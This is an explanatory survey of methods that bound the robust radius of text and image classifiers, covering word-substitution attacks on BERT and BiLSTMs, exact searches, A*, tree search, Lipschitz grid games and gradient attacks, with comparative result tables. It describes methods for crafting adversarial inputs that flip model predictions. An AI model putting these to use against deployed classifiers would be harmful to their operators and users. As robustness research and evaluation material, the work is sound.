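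In this version, PDP fails even with an unlimited $K$, because it stops at the third step, before trying B or C. Keeping every partial text restores the guarantee only if the search also continues through all the positions, which makes it exhaustive again.

For a two-class classifier, PDP's answer is exact when it is one or two swaps. Its first look-ahead tries every single swap on the original text, so it can't miss a one-word adversarial example. If it returns a text with two swaps, no single swap works, and the radius is exactly 1. An answer of three or more swaps could be too high.

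With three classes, PDP can miss an attack that needs only one swap, because it ranks texts only by the correct class's score. One swap might give scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, with the correct class first, and a swap at another position might give 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Only the second swap changes the prediction, but PDP selects the position of the first because the correct class's score is lower there. Ranking by margin, or checking the predicted class during the look-ahead, would fix this.

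### How much tighter the upper bounds became

Yang and colleagues tested PDP on short film reviews, averaging 20 words, and long ones, averaging 215. A third dataset, SNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks could change only the second sentence, which averages eight words. They used two classifiers for each dataset: BERT, with 110 million parameters, and a BiLSTM, a much smaller network that reads the text in both directions. BERT was more accurate on all three, at 90% to 92%, compared with 82% to 91% for the BiLSTM.

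Yang and colleagues compared the dynamic-programming attack with TextFooler and with SemPSO, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of texts. All three attacks had the same substitution lists and the same limit on changed words, which makes the test fairer than many in the field. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complain that researchers often introduce a new search together with new substitution rules, so nobody can tell which change improved the results. They also want studies to account for the number of queries each attack makes, which Yang and colleagues didn't hold equal.

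Each cell below gives the share of texts the attack fooled, followed by the average share of words it changed. The last column shows the number of texts for which PDP needed fewer swaps than both other attacks.

| Texts and classifier | TextFooler | SemPSO | PDP | PDP alone had fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, BiLSTM | 55.0%; 12.1% | 72.3%; 10.6% | 74.4%; 10.4% | 33 |
| Short reviews, BERT | 33.8%; 14.0% | 60.7%; 12.1% | 65.0%; 11.8% | 30 |
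| Long reviews, BiLSTM | 85.4%; 6.8% | 94.7%; 4.6% | 98.9%; 3.1% | 599 |
| Long reviews, BERT | 71.4%; 8.5% | 87.1%; 4.3% | 89.9%; 2.9% | 498 |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 59.2%; 15.8% | 50.5%; 16.0% | 76.4%; 14.9% | 31 |
| SNLI, BERT | 63.6%; 15.8% | 58.7%; 16.1% | 84.5%; 15.1% | 30 |

Neither of the other attacks ever used fewer swaps than PDP, but on short texts PDP rarely used fewer than both of them. It did so on only 30 of the 621 short reviews where it fooled BERT. Its main advantage on short texts was that it succeeded on more of them, especially in SNLI, where its success rate was 26 percentage points above SemPSO's for both classifiers.

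The bounds were much tighter on long reviews. PDP found the smallest adversarial example for more than half of the reviews on which it fooled BERT, and it changed 4.52 words on average. This is probably because a long review has far more possible combinations of swaps, so a poor early choice is more likely to lead to extra swaps.

The averages may also understate the improvement. Each attack's average seems to cover only the texts that attack flipped, so PDP's would include difficult texts that the others did not flip.

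### The lower bounds, and how often the two met

The table shows the share of texts in which no combination of swaps changed the prediction. Yang and colleagues' exhaustive check gave exact figures for BERT on short film reviews, and lower bounds for the other datasets and for the BiLSTM.

| Texts and classifier | 1 swap | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, BiLSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
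| Short reviews, BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Long reviews, BiLSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | – |
| Long reviews, BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | – |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| SNLI, BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

BERT is more accurate on both film reviews and SNLI, but it has the larger robust regions for film reviews and the smaller ones for SNLI. A single word swap is enough to change its answer for 71% of the SNLI sentence pairs. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) reports that a significant portion of the adversarial examples from existing methods change only one word, and introduces a separate measure of robustness for that case. When one swap is enough, an attacker can try every single-word swap and doesn't need an elaborate search.

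The exhaustive check finds the exact radius for most short texts, so they don't need PDP's bound. With BERT, it did so for 67.5% of the short reviews. The rest have a radius of at least 4, so if PDP found an adversarial example with five swaps for one of them, its radius would be exactly 4.

PDP is most useful on the long reviews. Proving that BERT's prediction survives every change of up to three words took an average of 6,448 seconds per review, or nearly two hours, and Yang and colleagues didn't report results for four. About 38% of the long reviews have an adversarial example within three swaps, while PDP found one of some size for about 90%. So for roughly half of the long reviews, the proof rules out adversarial examples with up to three swaps, and PDP provides the only upper bound on the number needed. If PDP's example has exactly four swaps, then four is the minimum.

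Yang and colleagues don't report how often the bounds met on the same text, and their aggregate figures give only a rough idea. On short reviews, PDP flipped BERT's prediction in 65.0% of cases, and the exhaustive search found an adversarial example within four swaps in 67.5%. This suggests that PDP misses few of the reviews whose predictions can be flipped, but the samples differ, and PDP's limit of a quarter of the words may be more or fewer than four.

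In *TextVerifier*, Sun and Ruan (2023) report directly that the two bounds meet. They first try every one-word change. If none flips the prediction, they combine the most damaging changes until it flips, then restore original words where they can, starting with those whose replacements contribute least. This gives an upper bound on the number of changes needed. They then try every two-word change, and so on, improving both bounds.

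For one review, the first round placed the nearest adversarial example between two and nine changes away, and the third round placed it at exactly three. Of about 900 texts that BERT classified correctly, more than 850 had matching upper and lower bounds after the second round. This rate is high partly because the texts were easy to flip, and the bounds meet at once when one or two changes are enough. Sun and Ruan also limited the length of the texts and the number of substitutes, and they acknowledge that the method is slower on long texts with many substitutes.

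Their upper bounds were tight even after the first round. On short reviews, their adversarial examples for BERT changed 1.57 words on average, compared with 3.15 for TextFooler and 3.39 for a particle-swarm attack. They compared their attack with six others but not with PDP, so it isn't clear which of the two gives tighter bounds.

### What keeping more partial texts buys

With a larger $K$, the attack can keep an unpromising text for longer in case later swaps make it useful, as with swap B in the example above. It also has to score more texts at each step. The main text of Yang and colleagues' paper doesn't give the value of $K$ they used or show how the results change with it, but studies of closely related attacks do.

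These attacks use beam search, which also keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) uses almost the same recurrence as PDP. At each step, it considers the texts from the previous step alongside the new ones, which has the same effect as including the original word in $S_p$. The main difference is that it ranks the positions only once, at the start.

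Against BERT on short film reviews, raising $K$ from 1 to 10 increased the attack's success rate from 89.0% to 92.6% and the number of queries from 101 to 516. The average share of words changed fell from 15.5% to 15.1%, with no further improvement after $K=5$. Combining two sources of substitutes had a larger effect, lowering the share of words changed from 15.3% to 11.7% with $K=1$. However, longer substitution lists change the threat model, so the adversarial examples with fewer changed words don't tighten the bound on the original robust region.

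Yoo and colleagues compared search methods while keeping the substitution rules fixed. The greedy search they tested, which tries every remaining position after each swap and makes the best change, is practically the same as PDP with $K=1$. The results below are for BERT on Yelp reviews, which are generally long. The substitutes come from HowNet, the lexical database that Yang and colleagues also used.

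| Search | Texts fooled | Words changed | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank words once, by deleting each | 91.9% | 5.10% | 364 |
| Try all positions after each swap, keep 1 text | 93.2% | 2.52% | 3,668 |
| Same, keep 4 texts | 95.0% | 2.45% | 10,766 |
| Same, keep 8 texts | 95.6% | 2.42% | 19,810 |

The counts of changed words include only texts on which every search fooled the classifier, so the searches are compared on the same texts. Reconsidering the positions after every swap halved the number of changed words. Keeping eight texts instead of one then reduced it by only another 4% and used more than five times as many queries. If PDP behaves similarly, most of its advantage over TextFooler on long reviews comes from the look-ahead, and a larger $K$ would tighten few of its bounds.

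Another difference is that the beam search in this test chooses positions separately for each text it keeps, while PDP uses the same position for all of them. In the example with swaps A, B and C, a beam of two would keep A and B after the first step and find the pair B and C at the second, while PDP needs $K=3$ to find that pair.

A wider search can reduce the success rate when queries are scarce. *LimeAttack* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels. It reports that widening the beam at first made the attack succeed on more texts with fewer changed words. Beyond a certain width, the extra queries lowered the success rate, and the paper settled on a width of ten.

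### Criticism and later work

The most serious objection to bounds of this kind is that the substitution sets may allow swaps that change a text's meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT. They used people's judgements of individual swaps and a probability calculation to estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks didn't preserve the text's meaning. They also trained BERT on data similar to the attacks and added a processing step after training, which together brought the attacks' success rates below 5%.

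PDP wasn't among the four, and its lists of five close synonyms are stricter than some. But Yang and colleagues evaluated the attacks by success rate and words changed, neither of which measures whether the altered texts kept their meaning. Removing any bad substitutes from the lists can only enlarge the robust radius or leave it unchanged, so the proved lower bounds still hold. However, an upper bound fails if its adversarial example relied on a removed word and no other example of that size exists, so some of PDP's upper bounds may be too low for a threat model that allows only genuine synonyms.

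Members of the same team built a defence on the observation that adversarial examples are easy to find by searching but make up a small proportion of the permitted texts. *Word Level Robustness Enhancement*, by Huang, Yang and colleagues, describes a program that randomly replaces words in its input, classifies many such versions and takes a vote. The idea is that an adversarial example depends on a precise combination of swaps, which a few random replacements are likely to disrupt. For BERT on short reviews, the defence cut TextFooler's success rate from 48% to 9% and SemPSO's from 74% to 11%.

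Huang and colleagues tested the defence with those two attacks but not with PDP, which had outperformed both in their earlier work. The random replacements would make PDP's scores noisy too, so PDP might also do badly, but results from weaker attacks can't show that.

The team's later attack, in *A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement* (2022), uses a language model to write altered texts instead of relying on the fixed substitution lists. It doesn't need repeated queries to the classifier under attack. The texts are more fluent and varied, but the attack doesn't always succeed more often than search-based ones. Because its changes can fall outside any list set in advance, its successes don't generally bound the radius that PDP measures.

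## Which other searches bound the robust radius of text and image classifiers?

The pseudo-dynamic-programming attack gives an upper bound on the robust radius but doesn't guarantee a tight one, because it may discard a partial text that it needs later. Several other searches have stronger guarantees, but they usually require conditions that large networks don't meet or more computation than is practical for long inputs.

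### Greedy search

A greedy attack repeatedly makes the single change that helps most. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, describe a condition under which this is provably close to the best attack. They pick a wrong class as the target and let $f(S)$ be the highest score that class can reach if the attacker may replace words only at the positions in $S$. This score never falls as $S$ grows, because the attacker can always leave a word unchanged.

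The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a new position helps no more when the attacker already has a larger set. For any sets $A\subseteq B$ and any position $i$ outside $B$,

$$f(A\cup\{i\})-f(A)\ \ge\ f(B\cup\{i\})-f(B).$$

Finding the best $m$ positions is NP-hard in general, but if $f$ is submodular, greedy search achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest increase that $m$ changes can produce. At each step, changing all the positions in the best set would close the remaining gap to that largest increase, so changing at least one of them would close at least $1/m$ of the gap. After $m$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/m)^m$ of the original, which is less than $1/e$.

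This guarantee applies to the score after a fixed number of changes, not to the fewest changes needed. If the score must rise by 0.5 to reach the target class and the best three swaps raise it by exactly that much, a greedy attack may raise it by only about 0.35 after three swaps and need several more.

However, if a greedy attack on a submodular classifier falls far enough short, the guarantee also certifies that no attack with the same number of swaps can reach that target class. Suppose three greedy swaps raise the score by only 0.3. Then no three swaps can raise it by more than $0.3/0.632$, or about 0.47, so none can reach 0.5.

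Lei and colleagues state that two simplified kinds of text classifier are submodular:

- A convolutional network, which applies filters to windows of neighbouring words. The windows can't overlap, the final weights can't be negative, and the network has no dropout (randomly switched-off units) or softmax (a final conversion to probabilities). The attacker considers only substitutes that don't lower any filter's response.
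- A recurrent network, which reads words in order and here carries a single number from one word to the next. Its weights on that number must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave.

The claim about convolutional networks is too broad. For example, a network with a single two-word window, whose filter outputs $\max(0,\,s_1+s_2-1)$, where $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker has swapped word $i$ and 0 otherwise, meets all the conditions. Swapping either word alone doesn't change the output, but swapping both raises it by 1. The claim holds if each window covers a single word and each word has a single substitute.

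The result for recurrent networks is sound but narrow, because the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, isn't concave, and tanh and the sigmoid are concave only for positive inputs.

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked, a recurrent network with 512 hidden units and a convolutional one with three-word windows. They used a different greedy search for these, which picks five words at a time and tries the combinations of their substitutes. When it could change up to a fifth of the words, it fooled the convolutional network on 45.4% of news articles, compared with 28.4% for a search that changed one word at a time. The figures were 45.3% and 24.9% on spam filtering.

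Lei and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise from dropout, which they left on during the attack and which can hide the effect of a single swap. Trying five words together can also reveal swaps that work only in combination, which one-word greedy search misses.

### Integer programming

In *Robustness Evaluation of Text Classification Models Using Mathematical Optimization*, Tomonari, Nishino and Yamamoto (2022) find the smallest set of synonym swaps exactly. They write the attack as an integer linear program, which minimises a sum under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers.

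Let $b_{ij}$ be 1 if position $i$ takes its $j$-th permitted word and 0 otherwise, with $j=0$ for the original word. The program is

$$\min \sum_i\sum_{j\ge1} b_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\ge0} b_{ij}=1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

together with the requirement that the network's prediction is wrong. The sum counts the swaps, and the constraint gives each position exactly one word. The network receives $\sum_j b_{ij}v_{ij}$ at position $i$, where $v_{ij}$ is the embedding of the word, so its input is linear in the variables.

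The network's hidden units are harder to express because they aren't linear. A ReLU unit computes $y=\max(0,x)$. If $x$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, one extra variable $a$, which is 0 or 1, is enough to describe the unit:

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad y\le ua.$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $y=x$, and setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$. The solver searches the possible values of these variables and discards any group of values that can't improve on the best solution so far. When it finishes, its answer is the true minimum.

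This is exact only for piecewise-linear networks, which consist of linear layers and functions such as ReLU and the maximum. BERT isn't piecewise-linear, because it uses softmax throughout and multiplies computed values together. Tomonari and colleagues tested a much smaller network, which represents each word with two numbers and has a single hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. The network accepted texts of up to 200 words, and the solver needed a few seconds per text.

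The network was trained in three ways: on ordinary data, with added adversarial examples from TextFooler, and with added examples from the solver. SST2 contains extracts from film reviews, averaging nine words, and IMDb contains full reviews, averaging 159 words. Robust accuracy here is measured with no limit on the number of swaps.

| Training | SST2: accuracy | SST2: robust accuracy | SST2: mean minimum swaps | IMDb: accuracy | IMDb: robust accuracy | IMDb: mean minimum swaps |
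|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 28.0% | 1.99 | 81.9% | 0% | 4.81 |
| TextFooler's examples added | 82.0% | 47.8% | 2.31 | 81.5% | 0% | 5.86 |
| Solver's examples added | 82.0% | 51.6% | 2.49 | 80.7% | 0% | 7.28 |

On IMDb, robust accuracy is zero for all three networks because every review has some combination of swaps that changes the network's prediction. Only the number of swaps needed shows that the third network is harder to fool than the first.

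On all three networks, accuracy under TextFooler's attack matched the exact robust accuracy to three decimal places. TextFooler therefore found an adversarial example for almost every text that had one, but it often used more swaps than necessary.

For example, the network classified "an occasionally funny but overall limp fish-out-of-water story" as negative. TextFooler flipped the prediction by changing three words, so the radius is at most 2. The solver flipped it by changing only "funny" to "hilarious", which means the radius is 0.

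### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search uses random trials to decide which combinations of changes to examine more closely. La Malfa and colleagues apply it to word substitutions with a tree that starts from the original text. Each branch adds one more position to change, so a node three levels down stands for a set of three positions. The search repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Choose the most promising node at the edge of the tree.
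2. **Expansion.** Add a branch below it for each further position the attacker could change.
3. **Simulation.** For each new node, try 1,000 random choices of substitutes at its positions. Save any text that changes the prediction, and record the largest fall in the network's confidence.
4. **Update.** Pass the result back to the nodes above, so that it influences the next selection.

The selection step picks the node $v$ with the highest value of

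$$\frac{Q(v)}{N(v)}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(v')}{N(v)}},$$

where $Q(v)/N(v)$ is the average result of the node's visits, $N(v)$ is the number of visits, $v'$ is the node above, and La Malfa and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Suppose one node has averaged a fall of 0.3 over ten visits and another has had a single visit, with a fall of 0.2. If the node above them has had 11 visits, their values are 0.65 and 1.30, so the search tries the less explored node next.

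La Malfa and colleagues use the largest fall in each simulation because an average would hide a single effective substitute among 1,000 tries. The method guarantees only that the probability of choosing a suboptimal branch approaches zero as the number of simulations grows without limit. Any finite search gives an upper bound on the robust radius but does not show how tight that bound is.

When one word changes, the upper bound on the robust radius is the distance in embedding space from the original word to the nearest substitute that flips the prediction. The lower bound comes from linear bounds on the network's output as the word's embedding moves in any direction.

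The table shows their results for single-word changes to 100 texts from each dataset, using the 50-dimensional version of GloVe, a widely used embedding. The distances are L2, and the embedding's diameter, the largest distance between two words, is 7.07.

| Texts | Average lower bound | Average upper bound, where a swap succeeded | Words with a successful swap | Texts with a successful swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
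| IMDB film reviews | 0.133 | 0.390 | 5.1% | 39.7% |
| AG News articles | 0.04 | 0.438 | 10.8% | 22.4% |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.053 | 0.385 | 37.4% | 81.1% |
| NEWS short news texts | 0.013 | 0.405 | 34.0% | 96.5% |

La Malfa and colleagues' main results give much larger average upper bounds, between 65% and 95% of the diameter for this embedding. When the search finds no successful swap for a word, the averages use the full diameter as that word's upper bound, so they mostly reflect how often the search failed.

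Even with those words left out, the average upper bound is about three times the lower bound on IMDB and about 30 times on NEWS. The comparison is rough because the average lower bounds also include words for which no swap changed the classification. Part of the gap exists because the proof must cover every point in a region of the embedding, and most of those points correspond to no word.

The lower bounds were much larger for low-dimensional embeddings. On SST, the average bound for a convolutional network fell from 27.8% of the diameter with five dimensions to 0.2% with 100. With a 10-dimensional embedding, the certified distance for some words in IMDB reviews was larger than the diameter, so replacing any one of them with another word in the vocabulary could not change the prediction.

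The upper bounds depend on a loose threat model. The search drew on the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words in the embedding and filtered them by part of speech, which doesn't exclude opposites. In one case it turned a review from negative to positive by replacing "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently". These distances are therefore weak evidence of how well the networks withstand genuine synonyms. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that preserving meaning needs a method that accounts for context.

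### A* search

The A* search method finds the path with the lowest total weight through a network of points. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) uses it to attack spam filters, bot detectors and other classifiers whose inputs can take only certain values. Each point is a permitted version of the input, and each link is a single modification with its own weight.

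For each version of the input it reaches, A* adds the cost so far to a heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost of fooling the classifier. It then explores the version with the lowest total. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost.

With an admissible heuristic, the first adversarial example that A* selects has the lowest cost. Every other version in the queue has an estimated total cost at least as high, and its real total can't be lower than its estimate. If the attacker stops A* early, the lowest estimate in the queue is still a lower bound on the cost of an attack.

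It is hard to find a heuristic that is admissible but not so low that it is useless. Kulynych and colleagues get one by calculating the distance to the nearest misclassified point in the surrounding continuous space, whether or not that point is a permitted input. The nearest permitted adversarial example is also in that space, so it can't be any closer. Any certified radius for the continuous space can therefore guide an exact search among the permitted inputs.

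For a linear classifier with score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the distance has a simple formula. If costs are L1 distances, it is

$$h(x)=\frac{|f(x)|}{\max_i|w_i|},$$

because the cheapest way to change the score is to put all the change into the feature with the largest weight. If the score is 1.2 and the largest weight is 0.5, the remaining cost is at least 2.4. If each permitted change costs 2, the attacker needs at least two more changes.

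Kulynych and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that detects automated Twitter accounts with 88% accuracy. They divided most features, such as tweet count or account age, into 20 ranges. Each change moved a feature up or down by one range, or added or removed an app that the account had used to post.

For the 41 test accounts that the classifier labelled as bots, evasion took a minimum of 2.2 changes on average. Making the classifier at least 75% confident that the account was human took a minimum of 3.9. These minimums are exact, but they aren't L0 distances, because moving one feature by three ranges counts as three changes.

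The continuous distance alone would have been a poor measure of robustness here, because the true minimum cost was up to 26 times higher for ordinary evasion and up to 486 times higher for confident evasion. The distance was still useful as a heuristic, since A* explored up to 32 times fewer accounts than the same search without a heuristic.

Multiplying the heuristic by a number above 1 speeds up the search but weakens the guarantee. With a factor of 5, the result can have up to five times the minimum cost. In the ordinary attack, this factor cut the running time by a factor of about 1,000, and every result still had the minimum cost.

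This classifier doesn't require A*. Its score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, and the costs are small whole numbers, so a knapsack table with one choice per feature would also give the exact minimum. A* is more useful when costs or effects don't separate by feature, but then an admissible heuristic takes more computation.

Kulynych and colleagues also tried treating a nonlinear classifier as linear around each input and using the linear formula. This estimate can be too high, so it carries no guarantee. In their test, a slower exact search confirmed that it found the minimum every time, but the estimate took so long to compute that it saved no time unless they also weakened the guarantee.

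### A game on a grid of images

Pixel values can vary almost continuously, so a finite search of altered images leaves gaps between the ones it tests. Wu and colleagues close these gaps with Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a network's scores can change. For each class $c$ there is a constant $L_c$ such that

$$|F_c(X')-F_c(X)|\le L_c\,\|X'-X\|$$

for every pair of images. This holds for networks built from most of the usual layers.

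Suppose an image has a margin of 0.3, and the constants for the correct class and any other class add up to at most 2. The margin can't shrink by more than 2 per unit of distance, so no image within 0.15 of the tested one is misclassified.

Wu and colleagues test images on a grid, where each of the $n$ pixel values changes in steps of $\tau$. Every image is within $\tau/2$ of a grid image under L-infinity and within $\sqrt{n}\,\tau/2$ under L2. If the network classifies every grid image in a region correctly, with margins large enough to cover these distances, the region contains no adversarial examples.

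For a 28 × 28 image and steps of 0.01, each grid image must cover a distance of 0.005 under L-infinity and 0.14 under L2. If the constants add up to 2 in both cases, the margins must be at least 0.01 under L-infinity and 0.28 under L2.

Wu and colleagues also state the stronger result that the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid exceeds the true distance by at most these amounts. They assume that whenever a grid image is classified correctly, so is every image within the distance it covers. Under L2, this assumption can't hold for an ordinary image if the region contains an adversarial example on the grid.

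The reason is that a path of single grid steps from the original image to the adversarial example must at some point go from a correctly classified image to a misclassified one. In a 28 × 28 image, each grid image has to cover 14 steps, so the misclassified neighbour is well inside its range. A finer grid doesn't help, because the steps and the range shrink together.

Under L-infinity, the range is only half a step, so the stronger result can apply. Under L2, the method can still certify that a smaller region contains no adversarial examples.

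Wu and colleagues search the grid by treating the attack as a game between two players. One picks a feature (a group of pixels, such as the sky or a cat), and the other changes a value within it by one step. The game ends when the prediction changes or the image exceeds a distance limit.

If both players try to keep the distance small, the best play gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. If the player choosing features instead tries to prevent misclassification, the outcome measures how well the network withstands changes when a defender controls where they fall. In one illustration, an attacker who can change pixels anywhere in the image needs to change only two to fool the network, but an attacker restricted to the grass needs to change five.

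Monte Carlo tree search gives the upper bound in both versions of the game, since the robust radius can't exceed the distance to any adversarial example it finds. For the lower bound, Wu and colleagues use A* when the players cooperate and alpha-beta pruning when they compete. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can't affect the outcome of best play.

The A* heuristic also relies on Lipschitz continuity. If the margin is 0.6 and the Lipschitz constants add up to 2, the nearest misclassified image is at least 0.3 away. The search adds this 0.3 to the current image's distance from the original. That works under L1, where the lengths of successive steps add up. Under L2, two steps of length 1 at right angles end only 1.41 from the start, so the sum can exceed the real distance and isn't a reliable lower bound.

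A complete search would bring both bounds to the exact grid distance, but there are too many possible games for this to be practical. Wu and colleagues estimate about $1000^{20}$, or $10^{60}$, games for small images such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, and $50{,}000^{100}$ for the larger photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Users therefore have to stop early and accept a gap between the bounds.

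### Trying every small change

The Lipschitz results of Wu and colleagues don't extend to the L0 distance, which counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much each one changes. Ruan and colleagues instead try every single pixel, then every pair, then every set of three. For each set, they test a grid of values and record the combination that lowers the correct class's score the most.

Each round updates both bounds. If no set of $t$ pixels changes the prediction, the nearest adversarial example differs from the original image in more than $t$ pixels. For the upper bound, the method applies the most damaging changes one after another until the prediction flips, then restores any pixels it didn't need to change. A user can stop this "anytime" method after any round and keep valid bounds, provided the checks are sound.

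Ruan and colleagues tested two networks on handwritten digits. They ran three rounds on 5,300 images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, and the bounds met for most of them. The average robustness was 2.1 pixels, and the midpoint of the bounds after the first round was 1.97. One image, chosen as a worst case, had an upper bound of 27 pixels after the first round, but the second round reduced the gap between its bounds from 26 pixels to 1.

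The other network took full 28 × 28 images and had tens of thousands of hidden units. Ruan and colleagues ran two rounds on 2,400 images and report tight estimates for most of them. They stopped after two rounds because there are so many sets of three pixels. A 14 × 14 image has about 1.2 million and a 28 × 28 image has about 80 million, and each set has many combinations of values to test. The first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image on the smaller network.

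The published procedure has a flaw in its lower bound. In each round, it checks the prediction only for the altered image with the lowest correct-class score. With ten possible digits, another altered image might score higher for the correct class but higher still for one wrong class. The procedure would then report a region as safe even though it contains an adversarial example. Checking the prediction for every altered image would fix this without extra queries, because the program has already computed all the scores.

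Another limitation is that the search tests only a grid of pixel values. This proves a lower bound for all pixel values only if the remaining margin is larger than the most the score could change between grid points. Testing all 256 brightness levels would leave no gaps in an ordinary digital image, but covering every pair of pixels in a 28 × 28 image would then take about 20 billion tests.

Sun and Ruan's TextVerifier applies the same approach to text. It avoids both problems because it checks the prediction for every altered text and each word has a finite list of substitutes. When its bounds meet, they give the exact radius for those lists, excluding words it filters out at the start as unimportant.

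The two methods define the radius differently. Sun and Ruan report the number of changes in the nearest adversarial example, while the procedure by Ruan and colleagues records one fewer. However, Ruan and colleagues define average robustness by the distance to the nearest misclassified image, so it is unclear whether their average of 2.1 pixels includes the change that flips the prediction.

The next table compares TextVerifier's upper bounds after its first round with those of six other attacks. Each cell shows TextVerifier's average number of changed words, followed by the lowest average among the other attacks.

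| Texts | BERT | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 1.57; 2.23 | 1.46; 1.89 | 1.46; 1.65 |
| Long film reviews | 4.50; 4.87 | 2.12; 2.78 | 3.10; 3.38 |
| Yelp reviews | 4.12; 6.10 | 3.55; 4.02 | 3.58; 3.60 |
| News articles | 3.67; 5.96 | 2.72; 5.48 | 3.76; 5.98 |

TextVerifier has the lowest average in every case, though sometimes by a small margin. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attacks draw their substitutes from different sources and each average covers only the texts on which that attack fooled the classifier. One of the six other attacks also changes individual characters. The figures show that TextVerifier is a competitive attack, but they don't measure how closely the seven searches bound the same radius.

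As with images, the computation needed to try every combination limits the lower bound. Sun and Ruan capped news articles, long film reviews and Yelp reviews at 50 words, with 20 synonyms per word. A text of that size has up to 490,000 two-word changes, which a graphics processor can check in large batches, but it has up to about 157 million three-word changes.

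## How do search attacks compare with gradient-based attacks?

A search attack measures the effect of a change by running the classifier on the changed input. An attacker who has the network's weights can also compute the gradient, which estimates the effect of a small change to each input value. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Testing them one at a time would take about 150,000 queries, whereas computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

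### Gradient attacks on images

The standard gradient attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss $\ell$, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. One choice is the negative of the margin. Another is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Each step changes the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then applies the attacker's limits:

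$$X_{t+1}=P\big(X_t+\gamma\,\nabla\ell(X_t)\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the step, and $P$ returns the image to the permitted region. If the limit is an L-infinity distance of 0.03 and a step moves a pixel from its original value of 0.50 to 0.54, $P$ moves it back to 0.53.

PGD solves the fixed-budget form of the attack, in which the attacker picks a distance $\varepsilon$ and looks for the highest loss within it:

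$$\max_{X'}\ \ell(X')\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(X,X')\le\varepsilon.$$

In the minimum-distance form, the attacker looks for the nearest image that the network gets wrong:

$$\min_{X'}\ d(X,X')\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(X')\le0.$$

Only the minimum-distance form estimates the robust radius directly. A successful fixed-budget run shows that the radius is at most $\varepsilon$, and the change it finds tends to use most of that budget, because a larger change usually allows a higher loss. For a tighter bound, the attacker must repeat the run with other budgets. Halving the remaining range six times narrows it from 0.064 to 0.001. However, if one of these runs misses an adversarial example, all later runs use budgets that are too large, and the final bound is too high.

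The minimum-distance form is harder to solve because its constraint involves the whole network. The FAB attack handles this by replacing the boundary between classes with a flat approximation at each step and moving towards the nearest point on it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a general-purpose optimiser in a method called PWCF. PWCF merges the thousands of limits on individual pixels into one constraint, which speeds up the calculation. It also checks how well the solution meets the constraints and whether further steps are likely to improve it.

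The comparison used fewer than 90 photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The network had already been trained to resist small visual changes. Each figure is an upper bound on the radius, so lower is better.

| Distance | FAB: mean | FAB: median | PWCF: mean | PWCF: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 435.4 | 400.6 | 408.1 | 390.6 |
| L2 | 6.75 | 6.81 | 6.71 | 6.88 |
| L-infinity | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

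An L-infinity distance of 0.028 is about 7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. PWCF's mean bound is 6% lower for L1, but the two methods are nearly equal for the other distances. The radii vary widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of about 3.8 for L2. A test at a single budget would not show this variation.

### When gradient attacks miss

Liang and colleagues also checked the two forms against each other on 60 small photographs. For each one, they took the distance at which PWCF had found an adversarial example and ran a fixed-budget attack with a budget 20% larger. Every photograph therefore had a known adversarial example within the budget, but the attack still failed on 13% of the photographs under the L1.5 distance and 1% under L8. With a budget 20% smaller than PWCF's distance, the attack succeeded on about 2% under L1.5 and 7% under L8, so for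 those photographs PWCF's distance was at least 25% above the true radius.

The choice of loss can matter far more. On ImageNet-100, the network's accuracy was 75.0% without an attack. With an L-infinity budget of 0.016, PWCF reduced it to 47.7% using the margin but only to 73.9% using cross-entropy. Someone who ran only the cross-entropy version might have concluded that the network was almost completely robust. Liang and colleagues think the cause is poor scaling, because the cross-entropy gradient can grow so large that the constraint has little effect on the optimiser.

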